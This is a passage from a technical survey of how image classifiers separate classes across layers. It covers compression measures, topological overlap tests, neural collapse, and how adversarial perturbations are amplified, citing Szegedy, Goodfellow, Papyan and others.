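He and Su left the cause of the constant factor open. Researchers at the University of Basel have since built a simple model, described in the university's *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks*, that reproduces layer-by-layer separation. The most detailed proof concerns deep linear networks, which have no activation functions but still have a separate activation space at each layer. An early version of this theory, *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023), showed that a measure of separation improves at least geometrically from layer to layer in such networks if the trained weights meet certain conditions.

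Wang and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the rate. Their measure of compression is

C = Tr(SSw) / Tr(SSb)

C includes the scatter in every direction, whereas fuzziness includes only the scatter in directions where the class means differ. For two strips side by side, each 10 long and 0.1 thick, with their centre lines 1 apart, fuzziness is about 0.003. This suggests excellent separation, because fuzziness excludes the scatter along the strips. C is about 33, which shows that the strips are not compact clusters.

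The theorem is that each layer multiplies C by a factor of about

ε² / n^(1/L)

where L is the number of layers and n is the number of training examples per class. To fit the labels, the whole network has to stretch the directions that distinguish the classes by a factor of about √n. Balanced weights split this task evenly, so each layer stretches them by n^(1/(2L)). Each layer multiplies the remaining directions by a small number ε. In the simplest case that Wang and colleagues analyse, ε is the scale of the starting weights, which training leaves unchanged in these directions. Squaring the ratio of the two factors gives the formula. With six layers, 100 examples per class and ε = 0.3, each layer reduces C to about 4% of its previous value.

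Wang and colleagues also study the angles between class means. The theorem shows only that a lower limit on the smallest angle's measure rises linearly with depth, though they describe the growth in the angles themselves as linear.

The assumptions are demanding. The input must have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, and CIFAR-10 has far too many pictures to meet this condition. The examples must also be almost perpendicular to one another and almost equally long, and the classes must be the same size. The trained network must fit every label exactly with the smallest possible overall map, its layers must be balanced, and its small factors in the remaining directions must be nearly equal. Wang and colleagues derive these properties of the weights only for the case where the examples are exactly perpendicular, there are as many examples as dimensions, the starting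 weights are special and the training steps are infinitely small, but they give experimental evidence that the properties hold more widely.

They argue that the result applies to ordinary networks because the first nonlinear layers make the classes linearly separable, and the later layers then behave much like linear ones. When they replaced the last five layers of an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with linear layers, C still fell in a similar way.

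That supports the account of compression, but it doesn't explain He and Su's law. When classes are large, the theorem's conditions on ε require each layer to cut C to less than about a tenth of its previous value, a much faster rate than 0.818. The two measures also behave differently. He and Su point out that linear maps leave fuzziness roughly unchanged, so the activation functions must matter for their law. If the training examples are exactly perpendicular, each one differs from its class mean in a direction perpendicular to all the class means, so fuzziness is already zero at the input and the theorem describes only scatter that fuzziness doesn't measure.

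### Capacity and dimension

Cover's theorem gives another way to measure separation. In a space of N dimensions, a hyperplane can separate a typical random labelling of up to about 2N points, so the capacity for points is 2 per dimension. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky extended this idea to manifolds in 2018. A hyperplane now has to put every point of a manifold on the same side, which is harder if the manifold is large or extends in many directions. For manifolds of high dimension that are not too small, the capacity is approximately

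capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

R is the manifold's effective radius divided by the distance from its centre to the origin, and D is its effective dimension. With R = 1 and D = 100, the capacity is 0.02 manifolds per unit, so a layer of 1,000 units could separate a typical random labelling of about 20 manifolds. Halving the radius raises the number of manifolds to 50, and halving the dimension instead raises it to 40.

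Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to image networks and found that capacity grew through the layers as the manifolds shrank and their centres became less correlated. Correlation between centres has the same effect as moving the manifolds closer together. Stephenson and colleagues used the same method on speech networks in 2019 and found that words and phonemes became easier to separate in later layers, while differences between speakers faded.

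Capacity can therefore improve without the manifolds shrinking to points, so it fits DiCarlo and Cox's account of vision better than a measure of compactness does. But capacity is an average over random ways of dividing the manifolds into two groups. It doesn't show which classes remain close together, and the groups in a particular division can be much easier or harder to separate than average.

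Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the points locally, regardless of how many units the layer has. It can be estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 1/2ᵈ. This probability is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a plane and about 1/1,000 in ten dimensions.

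In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues applied this kind of estimate to trained image networks and found that intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Networks with a lower dimension at the last hidden layer tended to have higher test accuracy. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as the stage that makes classes linearly separable and the fall as compression. We can't confirm this from intrinsic dimension alone, because it is calculated without class labels. For example, if points from every class were mixed together along one line, the dimension would be 1 even though the classes weren't separated.

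### Testing separation against chance

A curve that falls with depth doesn't show how large a fall could arise by chance. Waagen, Rainey and colleagues addressed this in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (2019) with a measure based on a minimal spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that connects all the points of two classes. They counted the lines that join points of different classes. With 100 points in each class, the tree has 199 lines. If the classes are thoroughly mixed, about 100 of those lines join different classes, and the score is 0. If only one does, the score is 0.99. They then compared the scores of all 45 pairs of ten classes between layers, and shuffled the scores to test whether the difference could be due to chance.

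Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, measures the overlap between classes instead. The method takes 200 activation vectors from each class, reduces them to five dimensions with PCA and puts a ball of radius r around each one. The balls of each class form a region, and Majhi computes the Euler characteristic of the overlap between two classes' regions. The Euler characteristic is the number of pieces minus holes plus hollows, with further terms in higher dimensions. Majhi adds up its absolute value over a range of radii to get a total amount of overlap.

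Majhi then shuffles the class labels 199 times and repeats the calculation. The interaction quotient is the real total divided by the average shuffled total. It is about 1 if the classes are as mixed as random groups and approaches 0 as they separate. The probability that the real total would be lower than all 199 shuffled totals by chance is 1 in 200.

On CIFAR-10, Majhi measured a ResNet-56 after its first layer, the stem, and after each of the three stages that follow. The average quotient over all pairs of classes fell from 0.72 to 0.63, 0.57 and 0.18, so most of the separation happened in the last stage. Cats and dogs were indistinguishable from randomly relabelled groups until after the first stage, and their quotient was still 0.53 at the end. In raw MNIST pixels, the most entangled pair was 4 and 9, at 0.61, and the least entangled was 0 and 1, at 0.05.

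The method also gives the radius at which classes overlap. Two classes first touch when the radius reaches half the smallest distance between their points. In the deepest stage of the networks Majhi examined, all ten classes overlapped at about twenty times the radius at which the first pair did. Overlaps among three classes were usually weaker than the strongest overlap between two of them. This was true of 99.5% of triples in deep layers, but unstructured groups of points gave the same result 83% of the time.

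To compare two layers, Majhi instead splits the images into eight groups and measures the difference in overlap between the layers for each group, after dividing out the scale of the activations. If the layers do not really differ, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the chance that all eight have the same sign is 2 in 256, or about 0.8%. Testing many pairs of classes will produce some false positives, so Majhi also corrects for the number of tests.

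The same test can compare two points in training. In 12,375 comparisons on five ResNet-20 networks, 2,707 changes were significant, and 2,026 of those were decreases in overlap. Most of the significant changes came in the first eight passes through the data. A stricter correction left only 254 significant changes, all in the first pass. Over training, the average quotient fell from 0.78 to 0.16 at the last stage, but only from 0.76 to 0.73 at the stem.

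Such tests can easily go wrong if the scale isn't divided out. In an earlier version of the analysis, which skipped this step, Majhi got 5,633 significant changes, and all of those in the first pass were increases in overlap. The activation vectors had spread out during that pass, which increased the raw total even though the classes were separating. GDV, fuzziness and C avoid this error because they are ratios or use rescaled units.

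Majhi's measure also has limitations. A ring-shaped overlap has one piece and one hole, so its Euler characteristic is 0, the same as for no overlap. Majhi checked for this pattern in all 52,650 measurements and never found it. The reduction to five dimensions can also make separate classes appear to overlap. The share of a point's five nearest neighbours that belong to the other class ranks pairs of classes just as well. In the ResNet-56, that share fell from 0.36 to 0.03.

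### Untrained networks and random labels

Classes are already partly separated in an untrained network because they are partly separated in the raw pixels. Raw CIFAR-10 images had an average quotient of 0.742, and the last stage of a ResNet-20 with random weights had 0.744. In Majhi's untrained networks, between 34 and 40 of the 45 class pairs were significantly separated. The right baseline for a trained layer is therefore the same layer with random weights, and a quotient of 0.72 at the stem doesn't show that training has improved separation there.

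Majhi also trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with randomly assigned labels, which it memorised almost perfectly. It predicted the true labels of new pictures no better than chance. The table compares this network's average quotients, measured on the training pictures with their random labels, to those of the ResNet-56 trained on true labels.

| Network | Stem | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
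| ResNet-56, true labels | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-20, random labels | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

When the network was trained on random labels, the classes stayed completely mixed until the last stage, which separated all 45 pairs. So strong separation at the end of a network is no evidence that it has learned anything general about its classes. The gradual increase in separation across the earlier stages is better evidence, because memorisation did not produce it.

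The average quotient does not always fall steadily, even with true labels. In a vision transformer (an attention-based image network) that Majhi trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it fell to 0.31 at the sixth block, then rose to 0.39 at the last hidden layer. The share of neighbours from other classes kept falling over those layers, so whether separation got worse depends on the measure. In a larger transformer pretrained on other images, the quotient fell steadily from 0.68 to 0.13.

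Better separation doesn't always accompany better accuracy. Majhi compared 96 residual networks that differed in depth, width and training method. Training on randomly shifted and mirrored pictures lowered the last-stage quotient for 44 of the 45 pairs and raised test accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, raised accuracy by 3.3 points but slightly increased the quotient for 32 pairs. *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation* (Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues, 2023) argues that too much separation can lead to overfitting, because the features that carry over to new pictures require some entanglement between classes.

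## How are the classes arranged at the last hidden layer?

If training continues long enough, the activation vectors of each class at the last hidden layer converge towards a single point, and the class means spread out in a symmetric pattern. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported this pattern across many image networks and named it neural collapse. It is not a malfunction, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes it from model collapse, in which generative models get worse as they train on their own output.

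### Training past zero error

Papyan and colleagues trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven data sets, from MNIST to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every class in a data set had the same number of training pictures. They trained 480 networks to try different learning rates, and kept the one with the best final test accuracy for each of the 21 combinations of network type and data set. Training lasted 300 or 350 passes through the data. They use "terminal phase" to mean the part of training after the network classifies practically every training picture correctly.

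The loss can still fall in the terminal phase because it depends on how confident the network is. Suppose there are ten classes and the true class leads each of the others by 2 points. The network's answer is right, but its probability for the true class is only 0.45 and the loss is 0.80. A lead of 5 points lowers the loss to 0.06, and a lead of 10 lowers it to 0.0004. Training therefore keeps moving the activation vectors, and Papyan and colleagues found four tendencies:

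- **NC1:** The scatter within each class shrinks towards zero compared with the scatter of the class means. Their measure is He and Su's separation fuzziness divided by the number of classes.
- **NC2:** The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible. This arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.
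- **NC3:** The readout's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean, again measured from the overall mean.
- **NC4:** The readout comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the activation vector.

The last two follow from the first two if the readout is the best possible one for its activations, whether "best" means the smallest squared error or the widest margin. To see why NC4 follows, measure an activation vector h and the class means m from the overall mean. The squared distance from h to a class mean is

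|h − m|² = |h|² − 2 h·m + |m|²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last, because the means have equal lengths. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest h·m. By NC3, its class also has the highest score.

Collapse is a matter of degree, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its signs appear before the terminal phase begins. In 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, Papyan and colleagues measured higher test accuracy at the end of training than at the start of the terminal phase. The median gain was only 0.35 percentage points, and the DenseNet on ImageNet lost 2.7 points. They also found that fooling the networks took larger perturbations at the end of training. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of collapse, since the rest of the network was changing too.

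### Ten classes in nine dimensions

The classes of CIFAR-10 are equally large, so their ten means, measured from the overall mean, add up to zero. Suppose each has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum consists of ten products of a mean with itself and ninety products of two different means:

0 = |m₁ + m₂ + … + m₁₀|² = 10 + 90c

So c = −1/9, an angle of about 96.4 degrees. Ten vectors of equal length can't all be further apart than this, because a smaller cosine would make the squared length of their sum negative. By the same calculation, two classes lie at opposite ends of a line, three at the corners of an equilateral triangle and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

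Suppose a layer has ten units and each of ten classes activates only its own unit. The mean of the first class is (1, 0, …, 0), and the overall mean is 0.1 in every coordinate. Subtracting the overall mean gives (0.9, −0.1, …, −0.1), whose squared length is 0.9. The dot product of two such vectors is −0.1, so their cosine is −1/9. The example also shows how a ReLU layer can have this arrangement even though its outputs are never negative. The original means are perpendicular, and the angles widen past 90 degrees only when we subtract the overall mean.

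The ten centred means need exactly nine dimensions. Since they add up to zero, any one of them is determined by the other nine. There is no second relation of this kind, because the squared length of a combination a₁m₁ + … + a₁₀m₁₀ is

(10/9) × [ (a₁² + … + a₁₀²) − (a₁ + … + a₁₀)² / 10 ]

and this is zero only when all the a's are equal. A ResNet18 typically has 512 units in its last hidden layer. If it collapsed completely on CIFAR-10, all 50,000 training pictures would land on ten points, and the points would differ in only nine of the 512 possible directions.

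The distance between any two of these class means is 1.49 times their length, so the cat mean is as far from the dog mean as from the truck mean. The decision boundary between two classes lies halfway between their means.

### Why this arrangement minimises the loss

Most proofs about neural collapse use a simplified model of the network. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, remove all the layers before the readout and let training choose the activation vectors directly. The quantity to minimise is

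average loss + (λ_W/2)|W|² + (λ_H/2)|H|² + (λ_b/2)|b|²

where W and b are the readout's weights and constants, and H is the table of all the activation vectors. The penalties play the role of weight decay. Without them, the loss could always be lowered by making the scores larger. The justification for treating the activations as free variables is that a large enough network can produce almost any activations on its training pictures.

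In this model, each class shrinks to a point because moving any two different vectors of a class to their average lowers the penalty on squared length. The move can't raise the average loss, because the loss is a convex function of the activation vector. For example, if two cat pictures have the activation vectors (3, 1) and (5, 1), moving both to (4, 1) reduces their average squared length from 18 to 17.

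The weight vectors line up with the means because the dot product of two vectors of given lengths is largest when they point the same way. The average cosine between ten vectors of equal length can't go below −1/9, so at that limit, moving one pair further apart brings others closer together. This trade-off favours equal angles, because the loss rises more when a lead shrinks than it falls when a lead grows by the same amount.

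Zhu and colleagues prove that every global minimum has this form if the classes are the same size and the layer has at least as many dimensions as classes. If it has more dimensions than classes, there are no other local minima, and gradient descent from a random start will almost surely reach the collapsed arrangement. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) study a similar model that caps the average squared length of the activations, and show that collapse doesn't occur if the cap uses any other norm.

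Papyan and colleagues derive the same arrangement by solving a different problem. They place the class means within distance 1 of the origin, add random noise of size σ, equal in all directions, and find the means that minimize the error rate. For small σ, the error rate shrinks roughly like exp(−β/σ²). The simplex gives the largest possible β, which is about 0.28 for ten classes. Perpendicular means would give 0.25, so the exact angle adds little to the benefit of keeping the classes well apart.

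### What the model leaves out

The model doesn't include the images, so its solution is the same whether the labels are right or random. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Large enough networks memorised the labels and their activations collapsed, which supports the model's assumption that activations can vary freely. Collapse, like the class separation in Majhi's random-label experiment, is therefore not evidence that a network has learned to generalise.

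They also trained a ResNet18 with three optimisation algorithms. All three led to collapse, but test accuracy differed notably. They concluded that collapse doesn't depend on the algorithm, but *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) disputes this.

*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) argues that activations in practice only approach collapse, and that models with free activations can't describe how collapse develops from layer to layer. Later theoretical work takes the inputs into account, at first in small networks. *Beyond Unconstrained Features* (2024) studies shallow networks with general data, and *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyzes training when the input classes already point in different directions. In *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025), Súkeník,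 Lampert and Mondelli prove that the best solutions for these architectures are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to collapse as depth increases. This makes the simplified model more credible for deep networks, though it doesn't guarantee that training finds the best solutions.

### Collapse in earlier layers

The earlier layers show the same tendencies more weakly. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) found in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* that the relative scatter within classes falls with depth, as He and Su also found. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured some collapse in most hidden layers of a variety of networks, usually more in the deeper layers, in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*.

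The last hidden layer may also collapse before the earlier ones. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits. The third hidden layer collapsed earliest and furthest, the second followed, and the first collapsed least. They suggest that once the last layer has settled, it drives the layer before it to collapse, but they call this single experiment preliminary.

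In theory, whether complete collapse in many layers is optimal depends on the number of classes. In *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023) treat the activations at an early layer as free variables and follow them with any number of ReLU layers. For two classes and a squared-error loss, they prove that the best solution is collapsed at all of these layers, unless the penalties are so strong that the best solution sets everything to zero. Their layers have no added constants, so the class means are perpendicular, as in the ten-unit example before centring.

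They also checked whether a real network could produce the activations that the model assumes. They trained the model until it collapsed, attached its frozen layers to a ResNet20 with random weights, and trained the ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. The ResNet20 learned to produce activations that restored the collapse.

With more classes and enough layers, the result no longer holds. The same three researchers showed this in *Neural Collapse vs. Low-Rank Bias* (2024). The reason is that weight decay in a deep network mainly penalises the number of directions that the layers have to carry. To stretch one direction by a factor s over L layers, it is cheapest to stretch it by s^(1/L) in each layer, at a total cost proportional to

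L × s^(2/L)

Raising s from 1 to 100 multiplies this penalty by 10,000 in a single layer, but by only 2.5 over ten layers. In a deep network, extra strength therefore adds little to the penalty, while each extra direction adds its own penalty in every layer. The middle layers can reduce the total by squeezing the class means into fewer directions than the symmetric arrangement needs, and later ReLUs can spread them out again. Each class can still shrink to a point in such a solution. If its pictures have different vectors at the free layer, replacing them all with the one that has the lowest combined loss and penalty never raises the total.

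So theory gives a reason to expect compact classes in the middle of a network, but not equally spaced ones. Some later proofs of collapse add conditions that rule out the lower-loss solutions. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2025), for example, considers networks that end in several linear layers, which can't spread the class means out again. For fully linear networks, *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) extends Wang and colleagues' analysis of depth to include width.

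### New pictures

Most of this work measures collapse on training pictures. Hui and colleagues define two versions for new pictures. In strong test collapse, every new picture lands on the point of its correct class. In weak test collapse, every new picture lands on one of the class points, even if it is the wrong one. Both definitions must hold for training sets of every size. This makes the strong version unrealistic, because a network trained on ten pictures would have to classify new ones as well as any classifier could.

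They found neither version in practice. When they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the scatter within classes fell close to zero on the training pictures but levelled off at a much higher value on the test pictures. Other networks and data sets showed a similar gap. Even the training pictures didn't always collapse fully, for example with a VGG network on CIFAR-10.

Hui and colleagues found that with more training data, test pictures clustered better and training pictures clustered worse, as measured by relative scatter. They varied the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 pictures and stopped each run at the same very low loss. They expect the scatter of training pictures to vanish for every set size if training continues indefinitely, so the worse clustering of training pictures may only reflect how quickly each network collapses.

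They conclude that collapse has more to do with how training lowers the loss than with how well a network handles new pictures. But NC4 does carry over to new pictures. Papyan and colleagues checked it on test images and found that the readout increasingly agreed with the rule of choosing the nearest training mean. A new picture can therefore lie well outside its class's tight training cluster and still get the right label, as long as no other class mean is closer.

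### Lost detail and uneven classes

Complete collapse would erase every difference between pictures that share a label. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained to sort the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. If all pictures, including new ones, land on two points, a readout later trained to recover the ten classes can assign only one class to each point. It can therefore get at most two classes right, which limits its accuracy to 20%.

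Real networks keep some of this detail because they never collapse completely. To see how much harm collapse does, Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet18 to separate four kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle and saved copies along the way. They then retrained each copy to recognise all eight classes. The more collapsed copies reached lower accuracy. A similar experiment with odd and even MNIST digits gave the same result. The loss of detail may explain why it helps to add a few extra layers before the readout during training and discard them before reusing the network for another task. Wang and colleagues argue that the earlier, less compressed layers retain more information that the new task can use.

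The symmetric arrangement also depends on the classes being equally large. Fang and colleagues predicted from their simplified model that if some classes have far fewer pictures than others, the readout's weight vectors for the small classes will merge, so the readout can't distinguish those classes. The merger happens at a finite ratio of class sizes, and even below that ratio the small classes are closer together than the large ones. Fang and colleagues confirmed this with VGG networks on versions of CIFAR-10 with seven large classes and three small ones, where the small classes merged at close to the predicted ratio.

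### More classes than dimensions

A simplex of K classes needs K − 1 dimensions, so the 512 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet18 can hold at most 513 classes in this arrangement, too few for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Zhu and colleagues mention recommendation systems and document retrieval as applications where classes can far outnumber the layer's units. Language models have the same problem because they have tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

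In these cases, some pairs of classes must be closer together than others. For example, four class means spaced evenly around a circle form a square, with neighbours 90 degrees apart and opposite corners 180 degrees apart. In three dimensions, all four could be 109.5 degrees apart. The softmax code, one proposed generalisation of the simplex, places the means on a sphere to give the class that is hardest to separate from the rest as much room as possible. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) examines how a network's depth relates to these codes.

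## How does a tiny input change become a move to another class's cluster?

By the last hidden layer, a well-trained classifier has gathered most pictures into clusters with wide gaps between them. An adversarial change is tiny in pixels but moves a picture at least halfway across one of these gaps, so the layers in between must enlarge the change.

### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a network give a picture x a chosen wrong label. They couldn't compute it exactly, so they minimised

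c|r| + loss(x + r, wrong label)

where c sets the penalty on the length of the change, and adjusted c to find a short change that still gave the wrong label. The search succeeded on every picture they tried, both in small networks for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a large ImageNet classifier. Over 64 AlexNet pictures, the average change was about 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps of an 8-bit image.

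Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. In one of the digit networks, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training pictures to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. So the layers must enlarge changes in a few directions far more than changes in a typical direction.

Some of these directions carry over between networks, so they can't be accidents of one network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks to classify digits, each on a separate half of the training data, and attacked the first. Only 5.9% of the resulting pictures fooled the second network, but 43% did after they scaled the changes up to a size of 0.1. Random noise of that size fooled it 2.7% of the time.

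### Margin and stretch

Let h(x) be the activation vector of picture x at the last hidden layer, and let m be its margin there. Let L be the largest factor by which the layers before the readout can stretch a distance, so that for every perturbation δ

|h(x + δ) − h(x)| ≤ L |δ|

Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. To change the label, the activation vector has to move at least m, so L|δ| must be at least m. Dividing by L gives

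|δ| ≥ m / L

No perturbation smaller than m/L can succeed. In the two-unit example, the cat at (4, 1) has a margin m of 2.1. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.7. If the layers never stretched a distance by more than a factor of 1.2 (L = 1.2), no attack that changes each value by at most 8/255 could get this cat classified as a dog.

Szegedy and colleagues worked out an upper limit on L one layer at a time. A layer's weight matrix stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, which is its stretch in the direction where it acts most strongly. The ReLU that follows can't increase a distance, because setting negative numbers to zero never moves two numbers further apart. The limit for the whole network is the product of the limits for its layers. If the first layer stretches a change by at most 3 and the second by at most 4, together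 they stretch it by at most 12.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits on how much each of AlexNet's eight weight layers can amplify a change, and these ranged from 2.75 to 11. Ignoring pooling and normalisation, multiplying the limits for the seven layers before the readout gives about 200,000. With a margin of 100, this would rule out only adversarial perturbations shorter than 0.0005, which is too small to be a useful guarantee. They stress that although a small limit proves a network is safe, a large one doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist.

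The product can be large just because it is a poor estimate. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) demonstrates this with the absolute value, a fold that a network can make from two ReLU units. The absolute value never increases a distance, so its true L is 1. But the layer-by-layer method can't give a limit below 2 for any ReLU network that computes it, because the method allows for both units changing the sum at full strength at the same time, although only one is ever active. Ten such folds in a row would give a limit of 1,024, while the true L is still 1. Folding is one way layers separate entangled classes, so a useful network can have a very large product without much real stretching. In the experiments in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022), the product was also well above the actual constant.

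Even the exact L describes only the worst case over all inputs and directions. The risk to one picture depends on how much the layers stretch changes near that picture, in the directions that lead to the boundary. A successful attack gives a lower bound on this stretching. If a perturbation of length 0.2 moves a picture across a margin of 2.1, the layers have stretched that change by a factor of at least 10.

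### Why a wide gap proves nothing

In a ReLU network, multiplying the last hidden layer's weights and constants by ten multiplies all its activations by ten. If we then divide the readout's weights by ten, every score stays the same, so the network gives every picture the same label as before.

In the two-unit example, the cat at (4, 1) moves to (40, 10). Its margin grows from 2.1 to 21, and the distance between the class means from 4.2 to 42. But L also grows tenfold, so m/L doesn't change and the same attacks work. So a wide gap between clusters isn't evidence of robustness unless we also know how much the layers stretch pixel distances. Measures such as GDV and separation fuzziness don't change when we rescale the whole layer, but they still don't account for this stretching, because they compare activation distances only with each other, not with pixel distances.

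Goodfellow and colleagues saw this happen in training. When they tried to make networks robust by adding perturbations of a fixed size to the hidden layers, training made the activations very large, so the perturbations became small by comparison. They usually got better results by perturbing the input.

We can also multiply only the first unit in the example by ten and divide its readout weight by ten. The cat at (4, 1) then moves to (40, 1), and again no label changes. The distance between the class means grows from 4.2 to 30, but the cat's margin grows only from 2.1 to 3.0. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, uses such transformations to argue that distances between hidden activations partly reflect arbitrary choices of weights, and that any method built on those distances has the same problem.

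Clusters don't make a network fragile either. Suppose the nearest pictures of two classes are a distance d apart in pixels. In principle, layers could map each class to a single point, with the points D apart, and stretch no distance by more than D/d. Every picture would then have a margin of D/2, so m/L would be d/2, and an attack would have to move a picture half the pixel distance between the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough network can approximate such a function, because it can be nearly constant around each training picture. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because it lowers the loss on the training pictures without directly limiting how fast the scores change between them.

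### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of input space. A random change would almost never land in one, but the pockets would be scattered so densely that every picture has one nearby. Other researchers blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

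Take a unit that adds up 3,072 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of size 0.01, and let an attacker change each value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. If every change has the same sign as its weight, every product is positive and the unit's output rises by

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.96

If the signs are random, most of the products cancel. The typical change is proportional to the square root of the number of pixels:

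√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031 ≈ 0.017

The two perturbations are equally large at every pixel, but the aligned one has about 55 times the effect. With n input values, the ratio is √n, so it grows with resolution. A 224 by 224 color photograph has 150,528 values, so alignment would multiply the effect by about 388.

This explains why noise is a poor substitute for an attack. It also explains why FGSM works, because in a linear model the gradient has the same signs as the weights. For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that a linear classifier for all ten digits was about as easy to fool as their networks with hidden layers.

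Training with random noise also failed as a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network with random changes of +ε or −ε at each pixel, and FGSM still fooled it 86.2% of the time, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Random changes are almost never aligned with the weights, so the training seldom includes the kind of change that fools the network.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets by moving one digit image steadily along its FGSM direction and recording the ten class scores. The scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers continued over a wide range. Broad regions explain more easily than tiny pockets why adversarial examples carry over between networks. If different networks learn similar weights from the same kind of data, a change aligned with one network's weights will be partly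 aligned with the others'. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

Radial basis function (RBF) units, which aren't close to linear, behaved differently. Each responds strongly only to inputs near one point. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of FGSM digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues couldn't train deep RBF networks well, and they suspected that the near-linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool.

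The strict form of the linear account is wrong. A ReLU network divides input space into regions and is exactly linear only within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that pictures and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that the FGSM direction crosses more region boundaries than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. That conclusion is too strong if the account needs only approximate linearity, since a score can rise fairly steadily even if its slope changes slightly at many boundaries. But these changes in slope matter in some networks. PGD does more damage than FGSM's single straight step on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) disputes the linear account with a different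 argument, based on the tilt of the decision boundary.

### Giving one picture another's activations

An attack that changes the label needs only to cross the boundary, so it doesn't show how far a small change can move a picture through activation space. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, tested this directly. They took a source picture and an unrelated guide picture, and looked for a version of the source whose activation vector at a chosen layer was as close as possible to the guide's. In symbols, they minimised

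|h(x) − h(guide)|²

over pictures x in which no colour value differed from the source by more than δ. They usually set δ to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which left no visible trace of the guide.

Most of the tests used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. For 100 random pairs of source and guide pictures, the target was the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. The network gave the altered picture the guide's label 95% of the time and never gave it the source's label, although the method doesn't use labels. In a neighbour test, the altered picture and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training pictures of the guide's class in 71% of pairs. On this evidence, an invisible change can put a picture well inside another class's cluster.

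The table gives the remaining distance to the guide as a fraction of the original distance between source and guide. The second convolutional layer is near the start of the network.

| Layer and weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Last hidden, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Last hidden, random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
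| Last hidden, random orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

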